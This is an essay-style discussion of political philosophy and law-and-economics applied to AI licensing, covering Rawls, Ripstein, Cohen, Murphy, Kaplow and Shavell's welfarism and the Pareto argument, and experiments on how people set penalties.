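In an invented example, ten companies own 1,000 AI chips each, and nobody makes any more. One of them, Acme, wants to grow, so every year it buys 10% of each other company's remaining chips at a price that suits both sides. After ten years each of the other nine has about 349 chips left, and Acme owns 69% of the total. After twenty years the nine together own about 1,094 chips and Acme owns about 8,906, or 89%. A new developer who needs 2,000 chips now has to deal with Acme, largely on Acme's terms. Nobody cheated or threatened anyone, yet she cannot get the kind of bargain that was open to everyone at the start.

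Rules for individual conduct have trouble preventing this. In the first year each seller sells 100 chips, 1% of the total, and it would be unreasonable to expect its managers to foresee the market twenty years later. A legislature can monitor the whole market and correct it with a tax, a cap on ownership or a duty to rent out chips on equal terms. Rawls wanted institutions to do this so that people could make their own bargains without tracing every distant effect. Hassoun suggested something similar in her reply to Huemer.

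Huemer would see no excuse for forcing Acme to do anything unless someone had wronged the new developer or Acme's position threatened some very large harm. Rawls holds that the rules that allowed this outcome can be unjust even if nobody who followed them acted unjustly.

### Nozick's small cases

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that a correct principle of justice should also hold up in small cases. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he applied Rawls's difference principle to a family. Under the principle, parents would devote their resources to their least talented child, and educate the others only if they agreed to spend their lives improving that child's position. Nozick thought that parents surely should not do this, and he asked how such a policy could then be right for a whole society to enforce. Huemer's story about Sam is a similar small case.

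The economist John Harsanyi raised similar objections and suggested that Rawls was letting the number of people involved decide which moral principle was correct. Rawls answered in 1978 that he had never proposed the difference principle as a basis for all morality, and that numbers alone don't decide which principle applies. Some companies have more employees than small countries have citizens, but their size is no reason to run them as countries. The parts of a society differ in their purposes and roles. A family brings up children who depend on one another's affection, whereas the basic structure sets the terms on which families, companies and strangers deal with each other.

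This rules out the inference from the family to the state, but it makes the theory harder to test. If small-scale cases never count, critics lose one of the best ways to discover that a principle is mistaken. Rawls could still test his principles against firm convictions about institutions, such as that slavery and religious persecution are unjust. Nobody has convictions that firm about AI licensing, which hardly exists yet, so people will keep using cases like the man who threatens the developer. A defender of the two-standard view has to say which difference between that man's role and the agency's makes the comparison misleading.

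### Public law and equal freedom

In *Force and Freedom*, the Toronto philosopher Arthur Ripstein (2009) draws on Immanuel Kant to argue that states have powers no private person could have. He observes that political philosophers often start from general moral principles and apply them to the facts that make government necessary. Huemer uses this method. Ripstein still states the puzzle much as Huemer would: how can ordinary, fallible people, just by holding offices, become entitled to do things that none of them may do on their own?

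Ripstein defines freedom as independence from other people's choices. His earlier article *Authority and Coercion* gives the example of a slave with a kind master. The slave may have many options, but he is unfree because the master could withdraw any of them. By this definition, the man who threatens our developer makes her unfree even if he only ever stops dangerous models, because she now trains models at his discretion. A licensing official would also make her unfree, unless his decision was more than his own choice.

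The chapter *Three Defects in the State of Nature* explains why institutions might need principles of their own. Following Kant, Ripstein imagines people who live without public institutions and argues that they couldn't settle what belongs to whom, however decent they were. If I fence off an unowned field, everyone else has to keep out from then on, and my wanting the field isn't enough to explain why they should. To settle this, they need a legislature, which can authorize everyone to acquire property on the same terms.

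Another problem arises when people enforce their own property rights. If I have guard dogs and weapons and you have none, I can take your goods while keeping mine safe. If you respect my property with no assurance that I will respect yours, you let me use you for my purposes. Ripstein concludes that only a public executive, which gives everyone this assurance, may enforce property rights. Two people who disagree in good faith also need a court, because neither has to defer to the other's judgment. Private associations cannot fill these roles because they have only the powers their members give them.

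The need for a court applies most directly to the case of the man who threatens the developer. He honestly believes he is defending strangers from a weapon, while she honestly believes he is attacking her. Ripstein argues that without a public authority, each may act on what seems right to them, and no answer binds them both. Even if he were better informed, he would have no right to decide, because she would still have no duty to defer to him. This is a reason to reserve the power for the state even if officials know no more than a well-informed private group.

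Ripstein agrees with Huemer that nobody may force you into an arrangement because it benefits you, or because you would have agreed to it under ideal conditions. He also accepts Vallier's point that property raises the same problem as political authority. Huemer takes property for granted and rejects the state's authority, whereas Ripstein concludes that nobody can fully own anything without a state. In Ripstein's view, a legislature may regulate how people acquire things but may not forbid them to acquire anything at all.

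This argument defends coercion under law and gives officials no general permission to use force. Kant allowed coercion only as the "hindering of a hindrance to freedom" (quoted in *Kant's Justification of State Authority and Its Limits*). An official who acts without legal authority loses his special standing, and Ripstein treats the act as a private choice. Bullock doubted that export-control law authorized the June order against Fable 5. If it did not, the order was private force on a larger scale, as Huemer would say.

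The critical note *Kant, Ripstein and the circle of freedom* objects that Ripstein's theory is circular because it tries to derive all rights from an idea of freedom that already assumes people have certain rights. Whether an agency interferes with the developer's freedom depends on whether she had a right to use her chips for a large training run. If a new law removes that right, enforcing the law takes nothing that belongs to her, so it is hard to see which licensing laws the theory could rule out. A Kantian can answer that the law must bind everyone in the same way and leave people able to own and use things. This requirement would exclude a license reserved for officials' friends, but it would not settle whether the licensing threshold should be 10^26 or 10^28 operations.

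Huemer would add that the developer never authorized anybody to act in her name. Ripstein doesn't claim that she did, but argues that nobody can have enforceable property rights unless some institution acts for everyone. Even if he is right, a further argument is needed to show that any existing government is such an institution. Ripstein himself distinguishes why public authority is needed from how it is possible.

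### Cohen on personal choices

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, shared much of Rawls's concern for equality but denied that justice applies only to institutions. His lecture *Where the Action Is* returns to his earlier argument about incentives. A surgeon might be willing to work full-time for $400,000 a year but only half-time for $200,000. If poor patients need her, the difference principle seems to allow the higher salary. Cohen objects that the surgeon helped make the inequality necessary. He argues that citizens of a just society would themselves accept the difference principle, and so would not hold out for the most that the market will pay.

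Rawlsians answer that the principle governs only the basic structure, so the surgeon does nothing unjust if she obeys the law and pays her taxes. Cohen asked what that structure includes. If it includes only rules with legal force, it leaves out customs by which wives do most of the housework or sons go to university ahead of daughters. Yet Rawls focused on the basic structure because its effects are profound, and such customs shape people's lives as deeply as many laws do. If the structure includes customs, it also includes the everyday choices that keep them going, so principles of justice apply to personal choices too.

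Cohen acknowledged that, by itself, this argument only removes the general objection that justice does not apply to everyday choices. Someone might still compare the surgeon to a player who scores as many points as possible within the rules, and Cohen relied on his separate argument about incentives to reject that comparison. He also did not want to persecute anyone. An unequal pattern of housework can be unjust even if the husbands who grew up with it deserve only part of the blame.

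xAI's sparse safety framework shows how a company can obey California's disclosure law without sharing its purpose. On Cohen's view, a well-drafted statute would not be enough to make AI oversight just, because executives and engineers could follow every rule and defeat the point of it. Justice would also depend on their habits and motives.

The philosopher Andrew Williams replied on Rawls's behalf in 1998 that principles of justice should be public. People can learn what a tax law requires and find out whether others obey it, but they cannot easily tell whether the surgeon wants more money out of greed or because the work exhausts her, or how much of her income she ought to give up. This is a good reply to the incentives case, but it is much weaker on housework, since everyone in the house can see who does the chores.

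### Murphy on the division of labor

In *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (1998), Liam Murphy, a legal philosopher at New York University, gave a different argument against separating the principles for institutions from those for people. He accepted that leaving much of justice to institutions is practical. A tax office can relieve poverty more efficiently than millions of people who each look for someone to help, and it spares them much of the burden. But people can divide work without following different moral principles, as a couple does when one cooks and the other cleans. Murphy held that the basic principles for designing institutions also apply to people's conduct, and that people should pursue the aims of justice by whatever means work best.

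Like Huemer, Murphy holds persons and governments to one standard, but he takes that standard from the goals of a just government rather than from the limits on what persons may do. His version could support high taxes and a strict AI license if they served those goals.

He thought the two-standard view was weakest where institutions are bad or missing. In Rawls's theory, people then have a duty to help create just institutions, if doing so doesn't burden them too much. But if a rich woman can relieve more poverty by giving her money away than by campaigning for a better tax law, it seems odd to say that justice requires her to campaign. Similarly, while the United States has no AI licensing law, a safety engineer may prevent more harm by repairing a dangerous flaw at her own company than by lobbying Congress.

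A Rawlsian can agree about the engineer, because the duties to help others and not to harm them already apply to her. The disagreement becomes serious when direct action involves force or deception. If the engineer and an agency have the same aims and differ only in efficiency, it is hard to see why she may not secretly sabotage a rival's dangerous training run when sabotage would work better. Murphy could point to the chaos that would follow if everyone acted on their own fears. Ripstein would say that she has no standing to decide for everyone, even when no chaos would follow.

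Murphy's argument therefore succeeds against anyone who defends the two-standard view only on the ground that dividing labor is convenient, but it does not refute Ripstein's position. Rawls's argument from accumulated bargains is more vulnerable, because someone who believes in one standard could say that everyone, including Acme, has a duty to preserve fair conditions for bargaining, and that a law is simply the best way to carry it out. *Institutions and Social Justice*, a 2004 dissertation, defends Rawls by arguing that Murphy and Cohen misconstrue how his two sets of principles work. On this reading, the separation follows from Rawls's idea of society as a fair system of cooperation among free and equal people, so a critic has to challenge that idea too. This clarifies the dispute but does not settle it, since Cohen thought that people who cooperate as equals would also care about equality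 in their private bargains.

### What a licensing body owes that a person does not

A private investor who declines to fund the developer can keep her reasons to herself, change her mind at any time and favor her friends. Under the two-standard view, a licensing body may not do any of these things. It would have to publish its criteria in advance, because on Rawls's account part of what makes something a practice is that people know its rules and can learn to follow them. Representative Jayapal's charter framework falls short of this requirement because it leaves "AI company" undefined.

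The rules also have to be general. Ripstein argues that if officials can change a rule in response to a particular case, there is only force and no law. He therefore wants one body to make the rules and others to apply them. Under Jayapal's framework, Congress would both write the law and decide the largest companies' applications. The FRONTIER Act separates these jobs more, since Congress defines the risk, the Secretary of Commerce applies the definition, and a court can review the final order.

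An appeal matters for the same reason. Without one, the official would be judging his own decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer usually has to wait for a final order before a court can help her. A Kantian might accept this delay in a real emergency but would object if provisional orders became the usual way to stop models.

A licensing body also needs legitimacy, both in the moral sense that concerns Ripstein and in the sociological sense used in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026). Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, calls a power legitimate in this second sense when the people subject to it widely believe that someone exercises it rightfully. He writes about the power of AI systems and the companies behind them, and argues that good performance does not secure this belief. Social media companies gave millions of people new ways to speak, but the public still asked who had put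 a few companies in charge of speech. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about posts, may improve how the company decides, but it does not justify Meta having so much power in the first place.

Abiri recommends that rules come from bodies the public already treats as authoritative, that people get reasons they can understand, and that an impartial reviewer can correct both a decision and the rule behind it. A licensing agency could meet these conditions and still be unjust, since people can accept unfair laws. But an agency that few people accepted would have trouble getting information and voluntary compliance from developers. By contrast, a person who wrestles a knife from an attacker isn't expected to win public acceptance first.

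These requirements leave open whether the principles for institutions should be consequentialist. Rawls let utility justify practices in 1955 but rejected utilitarianism in 1971. Ripstein denies that a public authority may weigh benefits and burdens to decide whether people can acquire property at all. A consequentialist can also support published criteria, general rules and appeals, since without them officials make mistakes and do favors for friends. But she would keep each safeguard only while its results were good, and would let a refused developer appeal only if appeals corrected enough mistakes to be worth the delay.

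## The argument that fairness should carry no separate weight in policy

A consequentialist who keeps appeals only while they do enough good could judge every other part of the law in the same way. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who teach law and economics at Harvard, defend this approach in *Fairness Versus Welfare* (2003), a summary of their book of the same name. They argue that governments should choose laws entirely for their effects on people's well-being and give principles of fairness no weight of their own.

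This argument is meant for people who design laws. Its proponents want everyone to go on keeping promises and blaming wrongdoers in daily life. They therefore reject Huemer's method of judging the state as people would judge a private person such as Sam. They would judge the agency's treatment of the developer by whether some other rule would have better effects on people, including her, not by whether a private person may treat her that way.

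### What counts as welfare and what counts as fairness

Both of their main terms are very broad. A person's welfare includes everything that matters to her, such as income, art, friendship, the happiness of others and even the satisfaction of a taste for fairness. Someone who feels better because a vicious criminal is in prison has gained in welfare, just as she would from drinking a good wine.

A notion of fairness is any principle for judging policy that gives some weight to something other than well-being. Suppose a senator believes that careless developers should pay for the damage they do. She is a welfarist if her only reason is that the prospect of paying makes developers careful, but she holds a notion of fairness if she would want them to pay even when it benefited nobody. Most people who care about fairness also care about results, and Kaplow and Shavell object to such mixed views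 only to the extent that they give weight to something besides well-being.

This argument is compatible with a concern for distribution. A welfarist works out how well off each person would be under a policy and then judges the whole pattern. Suppose a strict limit on computing power would leave Ann and Ben with a well-being of 10 each, while a loose one would leave Ann with 18 and Ben with 6. A welfarist who adds up well-being prefers the loose limit, by 24 to 20. One who cares most about the worst-off person prefers the strict limit, since Ben has 10 under it instead of 6. Both are welfarists because they consider only how well off people are, and not whether Ben did anything to deserve his 6.

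The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron found this use of "fairness" odd, since most people would call a concern for Ben a concern for fairness. He also complained that the book doesn't say which distribution is best. Kaplow and Shavell replied that they had some sympathy with the first complaint and largely conceded the second, explaining that distribution is a subject for other books. Waldron suggested that principles about who should pay whom might serve in the meantime as parts of a theory of distribution. Kaplow and Shavell doubted this, because a rule that makes injurers compensate victims helps the poor only if the victims are usually poorer than the injurers, and taxes can help the poor more directly.

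The law professor Daniel Farber gave more weight to their silence about distribution in *What (If Anything) Can Economics Say About Equity?* (2003). He pointed out that unless a policy benefits everybody, welfarists cannot decide what to do until someone chooses a formula for combining different people's well-being. They cannot choose the formula by asking which one produces the most social welfare, because answering that question already requires a formula. They need some other moral principle to decide how much Ben's 6 should count against Ann's 18. Farber added that nobody has found a convincing way to compare one person's well-being with another's.

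This objection shows that the thesis is narrower than it sounds. Even if the thesis is right, people who design an AI licensing law still have to make a moral judgment about who should gain and who should lose. But the objection doesn't show that desert or non-coercion should count, since a society could choose its formula for the sake of equality and ignore both.

### Where the appeal of fairness comes from

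Nearly everyone finds fairness attractive, so Kaplow and Shavell, who find it attractive too, must explain how so many people could be mistaken about its place in policy. They argue that principles of fairness correspond to social norms, which people learn as children or are born inclined to follow. Someone who lies, for example, feels guilty and risks the disapproval of others. The norms are useful because they stop people from taking advantage of one another. Judges and policy analysts bring the same feelings to their work, so a law that lets a wrongdoer off seems bad to them before they have looked at its effects. Kaplow and Shavell think it would be an ironic mistake to make people worse off for the sake of norms meant to make them better off. Their account is partly a claim about psychology, which researchers can test by asking ordinary people to judge rules and penalties.

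The everyday norm of burdening only those at fault may prevent much less harm in AI licensing than it does among neighbors. When a ball breaks a window, the neighbors can usually find out who threw it, and the thrower can usually pay. But if a stranger uses a model to build a weapon that kills a million people, there may be no proof that the developer was careless, and no company could pay for the damage.

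Jules Coleman, a philosopher of law at Yale, thought that such explanations prove nothing about whether fairness matters. In *The Grounds of Welfare*, Coleman (2003) gave the example of a surgeon who calls for a limit on malpractice awards after losing a malpractice suit. Her history is a reason to examine her arguments carefully, but she may still be right. He also pointed out that believing in welfare is useful, so if a useful origin discredits a belief, it discredits welfarism too.

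Coleman is right that the origin of a belief cannot refute it, but an origin can still weaken a feeling as evidence. If someone opposes licensing all developers only because burdening careful ones feels wrong, and that feeling was formed in dealings between neighbors, it is little evidence about AI laws, and she needs a further reason.

Kaplow and Shavell looked for reasons to give fairness separate weight and found none convincing. Defenders of retribution often talk about restoring a moral balance, which Kaplow and Shavell consider a metaphor, and even those defenders wouldn't punish most lies. Other principles are incomplete. "Wrongdoers should compensate their victims" doesn't define who counts as a wrongdoer, and it is unclear what counts as careless in training a model that nobody fully understands. A fair rule can also produce more of the unfairness it is meant to correct. If the "fair"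 sentence for murder deters fewer murders than another would, there may be more murders, more trials and more innocent people accused.

Coleman did offer a reason, arguing that welfare matters because people make plans and try to lead lives of their own. For the same reason, they need protection from others who ignore their interests, so the law should treat them justly. Satisfying preferences does not seem important enough to be the law's only goal, since people often regret getting what they wanted. This gives fairness a rationale, but a very general one. It applies both to the developer, whose plans a refusal would ruin, and to the people her model might help to kill, who also have plans.

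### When everyone is in the same position

Kaplow and Shavell's best-known argument relies on the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone is better off under one policy than under another, the first policy is better. Hardly anyone wants to reject this principle, but Kaplow and Shavell argue that anyone who gives fairness weight of its own must sometimes do so.

The simplest version concerns people who are all in the same position. Their example is car accidents among drivers who are equally likely to injure and to be injured, but it works just as well for AI. Imagine a hundred identical developers, each as likely as any other to cause an accident and to suffer from one. The government can choose between two rules:

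- Under a fault rule, only developers whom a court has found careless bear any burden. Carelessness is hard to prove, so accidents are common. Counting accidents and penalties together, each developer expects to lose 12 a year.
- Under a licensing rule, every developer pays 5 a year for tests and paperwork. Accidents become rarer, and each developer expects to lose 4 a year from those that remain. Her total loss is 9.

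The fault rule costs every developer 3 more than the license, but someone who thinks that only the careless should bear burdens will still find it fairer, because the license costs even the most careful developer 5. Whatever the numbers, if people are identical, a rule that is worse overall is worse for each of them. Choosing the worse rule because it seems fairer therefore hurts everyone, and Kaplow and Shavell ask to whom that choice is fair.

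Real developers are not identical, and most of the people a biological weapon would kill are not developers. Kaplow and Shavell accept that a serious policy will rarely, if ever, be better for everyone. They think the imaginary case matters because it is simple enough to judge with confidence, and because a principle that fails there is a poor guide to harder cases. They add that several famous tests of morality, including the Golden Rule and Rawls's choice without knowledge of one's own position, put people in this situation. A strong man might accept "might makes right" as a rule for everyone, but he would reject it if he had to assume that he would be the weaker party as often as the stronger.

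But not knowing one's position is different from knowing that all positions are the same. Rawls's choosers expect some people to end up much worse off than others, and they want principles that will protect them if they are among those people. The identical developers need no such protection. In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), the law professor Howard Chang similarly concluded that people in the developers' position could all agree to give up the fairer rule, and that this would not stop anyone from applying fairness in the real world.

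### The general theorem

In 2001 Kaplow and Shavell published a proof that does not assume people are identical. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) restate the result in a reply to critics, *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. The result applies to any evaluator who ranks states of the world by giving each a number. A state is a complete description of the world, including who received a license and why. W(x) is the number the evaluator gives to state x, and uᵢ(x) is how well off person i is in that state. The evaluator is a welfarist if W depends only on how well off people are.

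The proof is short:

1. Suppose that she is not a welfarist. Then there are two states, x and y, in which every person is equally well off, so that uᵢ(x) = uᵢ(y) for everyone, but she ranks x higher: W(x) > W(y).
2. Change y slightly by giving everyone a small extra amount, ε, of something that they all want more of, such as money. Call the new state y′. Everyone is better off in y′ than in y, and therefore better off in y′ than in x.
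3. Assume that W is continuous in money, meaning that a small enough change in the amount of money changes W by as little as one likes. If ε is small enough, W(y′) is still lower than W(x).
4. The evaluator therefore ranks x above y′, although every person is better off in y′. This contradicts the Pareto principle.

The following example is adapted from *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell 2000). A careless developer's model destroys a hospital's records. In state x, the developer pays the hospital $1 million in compensation. In state y, the developer pays a $1 million fine, and public insurance gives the hospital the same sum. Everyone is as well off in x as in y. Someone who thinks that wrongdoers should repay their own victims prefers x, and might give x a score of 100 and y a score of 90. Suppose y turns out to be slightly cheaper to run, and every citizen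 gets a cent from the savings. That person might raise y's score to 91 but would still prefer x, even though everyone, including the hospital and the developer, would be a cent better off in y.

Two states would rarely match exactly in how well off each person is, so the conflict may look unimportant. Kaplow and Shavell also sketch an argument that starts from more common cases but needs stronger assumptions. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben have 10 each under the strict limit and 18 and 6 under the loose one. Suppose the loose limit is also unfair, because officials exempted Ann's company as a favor. An evaluator who measures welfare by the total thinks this unfairness outweighs the extra 4, so she prefers the strict limit. If redistribution under the loose limit then gives Ann and Ben 12 each but leaves the favor in place, total welfare and the amount of unfairness don't change. She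 should therefore still prefer the strict limit, even though both would have 10 under it instead of 12.

This argument assumes that redistribution doesn't change how unfair the loose limit is. Once Ben gains as much as Ann does, he can no longer complain that officials sacrificed him for her benefit, but he can still complain that officials shouldn't do favors. Much of the later dispute is about which complaint matters.

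### Fairness until everyone objects

Chang and another legal scholar, Richard Craswell, separately tried to keep both fairness and the Pareto principle. Under their hybrid theories, society follows a principle of fairness unless doing so would leave everyone worse off, in which case it decides by welfare. Society would therefore choose the license for the hundred identical developers, and the insurance with its extra cent for the hospital.

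Kaplow and Shavell objected that the theories' verdicts change for no good reason. Suppose an unfair rule does each person $1,000 of harm but also brings each a benefit of $1,000 and a billionth of a cent. The unfairness then counts for nothing. If one person doesn't get the extra billionth of a cent, the unfairness counts in full. Chang thought this jump made sense because everyone would willingly give up the fairer rule in the first case, while in the second someone would not and so would have a complaint.

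Their other objection is that the hybrid theory can rank policies in a cycle. For example, three licensing regimes might differ in how many harmless developers the agency wrongly refuses, with every citizen in the position of either Ann or Ben.

| Regime | Wrongful refusals | Ann's well-being | Ben's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| C | 15 | 11 | 11 |

Ann and Ben disagree about whether regime A or regime B is better, so the two are ranked by fairness, and A ranks higher. They also disagree about B and C, and B ranks higher because it has fewer wrongful refusals. But Ann and Ben are both better off under C than under A, so C ranks above A. The theory therefore ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, so a legislature could not use it to choose among the three regimes.

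Chang avoids the circle by considering all the available regimes together. Everyone has a right to the fairest feasible regime, and people can waive this right if they all prefer another. If all three regimes are feasible, everyone is entitled to A but prefers C, so society adopts C. If A is impossible, perhaps because no agency could avoid every wrongful refusal, people are entitled to B, and society adopts B because Ann will not give up her right to it.

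The choice between B and C therefore depends on whether A is feasible, even though nobody would end up with A. Kaplow and Shavell called this absurd, because whether B is morally better than C shouldn't depend on a regime that nobody is going to choose. They also warned that interest groups might spend money to make an unwanted regime feasible, just to influence the choice between two others.

Chang replied that tradable rights always work this way. A tenant with a right to stay in her apartment may accept money to leave, while a tenant without that right has to leave with nothing. Even if both leave, it matters a great deal whether they could have stayed. This seems a good answer if the theory is about who is entitled to what. It is less convincing if the theory is supposed to rank regimes from better to worse, as Kaplow and Shavell want it to.

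They also offered a more extreme case, in which Bill is the richest and most unpleasant man in a society where everyone else is close to starving. A reform would greatly help all the others, but it would trivially violate one of Bill's rights and cost him a cent. If society follows fairness whenever anyone objects, Bill can block the reform. Chang answered that no reasonable theory of fairness would entitle Bill to a world where everyone else is starving. That is true, but it relies heavily on deciding what people are entitled to. A developer who claims a right to train any model she likes may or may not be in Bill's position, and we can't determine which from the hybrid theory.

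The theorem still holds after this exchange, but Chang showed that it depends on both continuity and the assumption that the ranking of two states ignores all others. Without continuity, for example, an evaluator could rank states by welfare and use fairness only to break exact ties, which would never violate the Pareto principle. Kaplow and Shavell said that they wouldn't take seriously a principle that a fraction of a cent could override. Chang's own theory gives fairness far more influence, since it uses fairness to decide whenever people's interests conflict, as they do in almost every real dispute about AI licensing.

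In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2003), a comment on the 2001 paper, the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden, joined by Chang, accepted the theorem for a single society whose members' preferences are fixed. But for specialists in social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, welfarism usually also requires using the same formula for combining well-being whatever preferences people have. The theorem does not establish this without further assumptions. Two societies could use different formulas for reasons unrelated to welfare, one adding up well-being and the other giving priority to the worst-off, without either violating the Pareto principle.

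Kaplow and Shavell agreed with the comment but thought it irrelevant to their purpose. People who want the punishment to fit the crime want it to do so within their own society. They would not be satisfied if all countries always ignored desert but differed in how they added up well-being. The reply succeeds on this point, because the comment offers nothing to someone who thinks a particular developer deserves a license.

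### Whether fairness is something to rank at all

Coleman's main criticism was that Kaplow and Shavell's book gives no standard for choosing between welfare and fairness. They define fairness as whatever gives weight to things other than welfare, so pursuing it sometimes reduces welfare, which they admit is a tautology. Coleman observed that it is equally true that pursuing welfare sometimes reduces fairness. In Carritt's case of the innocent man, a welfarist objects to the welfare lost by sparing him, while a defender of justice objects to the wrong of hanging him, and the example does not show which of them is right.

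The Pareto argument partly answers Coleman's criticism. If officials hang the innocent man, he loses his life. If the hundred developers give up the fault rule, none of them loses anything, so in that case sacrificing fairness is not quite equivalent to sacrificing welfare. But very few real choices are like that. When a license would save some people and ruin others, the Pareto principle does not determine whether to grant it, and Coleman's criticism applies in full.

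Coleman also remarked in a footnote that fairness is probably not something anyone can add up and maximize. A believer in side constraints can build a stronger reply on this. The theorem is about someone who scores every state of the world and counts fairness as one of the things that raise the score, whereas a side constraint applies to acts. If it is wrong to threaten the developer, the man who threatens her acts wrongly, whether or not the world contains less fairness afterwards. Nozick took this line in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where people's rights settle some matters and any ranking of outcomes only guides the choice among the remaining options. Since he doesn't put rights into the ranking, no proof about rankings can show that he has ranked anything wrongly.

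He can even agree that all hundred developers would be better off with the license, since he only denies that the government may force it on them. If they all agreed to the license, the objection to force would disappear. But they might not all agree, even though they would all gain, because a person may decline something that would make her better off, as in Huemer's example of the job offer. Coleman made this point against the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who had earlier defended the Pareto principle by arguing that nobody could object to a change that hurts no one. Coleman answered that people sometimes refuse what they would prefer because they think it wrong.

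A developer might also refuse out of self-interest. If she stayed out while the other ninety-nine took licenses, she would save 5 and still get nearly all the extra safety. Each of the hundred can reason this way, so a voluntary scheme may collapse and leave everyone losing 12 instead of 9. Someone who treats non-coercion as an absolute side constraint has to accept that the government must sometimes stand by while everyone ends up worse off. The theorem does not show that his view is contradictory. Huemer could avoid this conclusion when the stakes are very high, since he allows force in the lifeboat, and so could anyone who holds a threshold view.

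### What fairness can still do for a welfarist

Kaplow and Shavell accept that a welfarist policymaker has reasons to consider fairness, but those reasons all depend on how fairness affects people.

The most direct way fairness can matter to a welfarist is that people care about it. Suppose each of the hundred developers resents bearing the burden of other people's carelessness so much that the license lowers her well-being by another 4. Her loss under the license rises from 9 to 13, while her loss under the fault rule is only 12, so a welfarist should choose the fault rule. If the resentment adds only 2, her loss under the license is 11, and the license is still better. The size of such feelings is a question of fact, and it doesn't matter whether they are justified. But Kaplow and Shavell would not take every feeling at face value. After a horrible crime, a crowd may want to lynch the suspect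 in the name of justice, and its members may deeply regret this once they have calmed down.

Fairness can also be a useful, if rough, guide to welfare. Kaplow and Shavell note that making wrongdoers compensate their victims tends to discourage wrongdoing. Similarly, a regulator with few inspectors might start with developers who have broken safety rules before, because they are more likely to do so again. This guide becomes unreliable when a first offense could be catastrophic, since a clean record then gives little protection. A welfarist would stop using it in such cases, but someone who believes in desert would not.

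Principles of fairness can also keep officials in check. Kaplow and Shavell distinguish what their thesis means for policy analysts from what it means for government decision-makers, and a legislature of welfarists might have good reason not to let a licensing official judge every case by its effects on welfare. A rule that he may refuse a license only on evidence about the applicant's own model would sometimes give a worse result than perfect discretion, but officials don't exercise discretion perfectly. Rawls objected to telishment on similar grounds, and the same idea is central to institutional utilitarianism, which uses utility to choose institutions and then holds officials to their rules.

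The last use is in moral education. Kaplow and Shavell think it is valuable to teach and reinforce ordinary rules of fairness, because people who have absorbed them take less advantage of one another. The law might help or hinder this. If an agency gave licenses to companies that had lied in their safety reports, people in other industries might conclude that they gain nothing by being honest, and a welfarist would count that as a harm even if the licensed models were all safe. The size of the harm is hard to guess, since most people will never read an AI company's safety report or hear that it contained a lie.

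## Experiments on how people judge rules and penalties

A decade before Kaplow and Shavell's book appeared, psychologists were testing whether feelings of fairness shape people's views of the law. In most of these tests, researchers describe a wrong or an accident, change a detail that affects only what a penalty would achieve, and see whether people change the penalty. If they don't, they were probably thinking about what the offender did rather than what the penalty would do.

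### Penalties that would make things worse

Baron and Ritov (1993), in *Intuitions about Penalties and Compensation in the Context of Tort Law*, asked students, retired judges, economists and others to set penalties for hypothetical injuries. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999), in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, describe two of the cases, which concerned vaccines and birth control pills. In one, a higher penalty would make companies try harder to produce safer products. In the other, it would probably make the company stop selling the product, leaving less safe ones on the market. A penalty meant to protect future patients should be lower in the second case, but most people, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty in both. People didn't lower the penalty even when it was secret and the company was insured and about to close, so the penalty could not influence anyone.

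An AI regulator would face a similar choice if a heavy fine would put a fairly careful developer out of business and send its customers to less careful rivals.

*Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste* (Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther, 1993) reports a mailed questionnaire that put such questions to people closer to policy: legislators, judges, oil and chemical executives, environmentalists, economists and experts on waste policy. In one pair of cases, a company had followed government standards, but its landfill had still contaminated the groundwater. Respondents divided the cost of the cleanup between the company and the government. Making the company pay would lead companies to adopt cleaner technology in one case and to stop making a highly beneficial product in the other. Of 410 respondents, 317 charged the company the same share in both cases.

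Another question was about two waste sites that would cost the same to clean up. A company still in business had broken the rules at a remote site, where the waste could not harm anyone. A defunct company had left identical waste near a growing town, where it endangered people's health. About half of respondents (51%) would rather make the surviving company clean up its own harmless waste than the defunct company's dangerous waste.

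The respondents cared about blame, but few thought that only the blameworthy should pay. On average they charged a company 98% of the cost if it had broken government standards, 63% if it had followed them, and 47% if it had also used the best technology available. They still charged 42% to a company that had dumped waste in the 1960s, before any law covered it, believing the waste was harmless. Only about a tenth of respondents would have exempted every company that followed the rules. The fault rule in the example of the hundred developers burdens only the careless, so it is stricter about blame than most respondents were. A license that makes careful developers pay for tests may not offend them much, although the waste companies had polluted something and our developer has not.

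The answers hardly differed between executives, judges and legislators. But response rates ranged from 9% among legislators to 45% among judges, so the results are a poor guide to what each profession thinks.

### Penalties when offenders are hard to catch

Economists usually say that, to deter harm, a penalty should rise as the chance of detection falls. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky proposed that juries apply this idea to punitive damages, the money a defendant pays on top of compensation. If a company pays for only one in five of the injuries it causes, it must pay five times the harm each time it pays, or it will save money by being careless. In general, if a harm of size H leads to a payment with probability p, the total payment should be H/p, of which H is compensation and H/p − H is punitive damages.

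Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested whether people reason like this without instruction. They paid 699 people in Phoenix, Arizona, all eligible for jury service, to read about three injuries. In one, a five-year-old had swallowed pills from a bottle falsely labeled as having a childproof cap. The defendants had already paid $200,000 in compensation, and participants read that only 1 in 5, 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 such victims received any.

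| Victims who receive compensation | Punitive damages by the formula | Average award by the jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $800,000 | $1,012,069 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,800,000 | $973,268 |
| 1 in 100 | $19,800,000 | $893,769 |

The averages are calculated so that a few enormous awards don't dominate. The formula's damages rise about 25-fold from the top row to the bottom, while the jurors' awards fall slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. The jurors had instructions to deter as well as punish. The oil company Exxon paid for this study.

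The jurors had not been asked what they thought of the theory, so the researchers asked 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where first-year courses teach it. In one question, the tax authority has too few agents in Utah and proposes to compensate by setting higher penalties there than in California. In another, a judge cancels punitive damages against an extremely reckless employer because the injured worker was certain to sue. The students rejected the tax policy by 75% to 25% and the judge's decision by an even larger margin.

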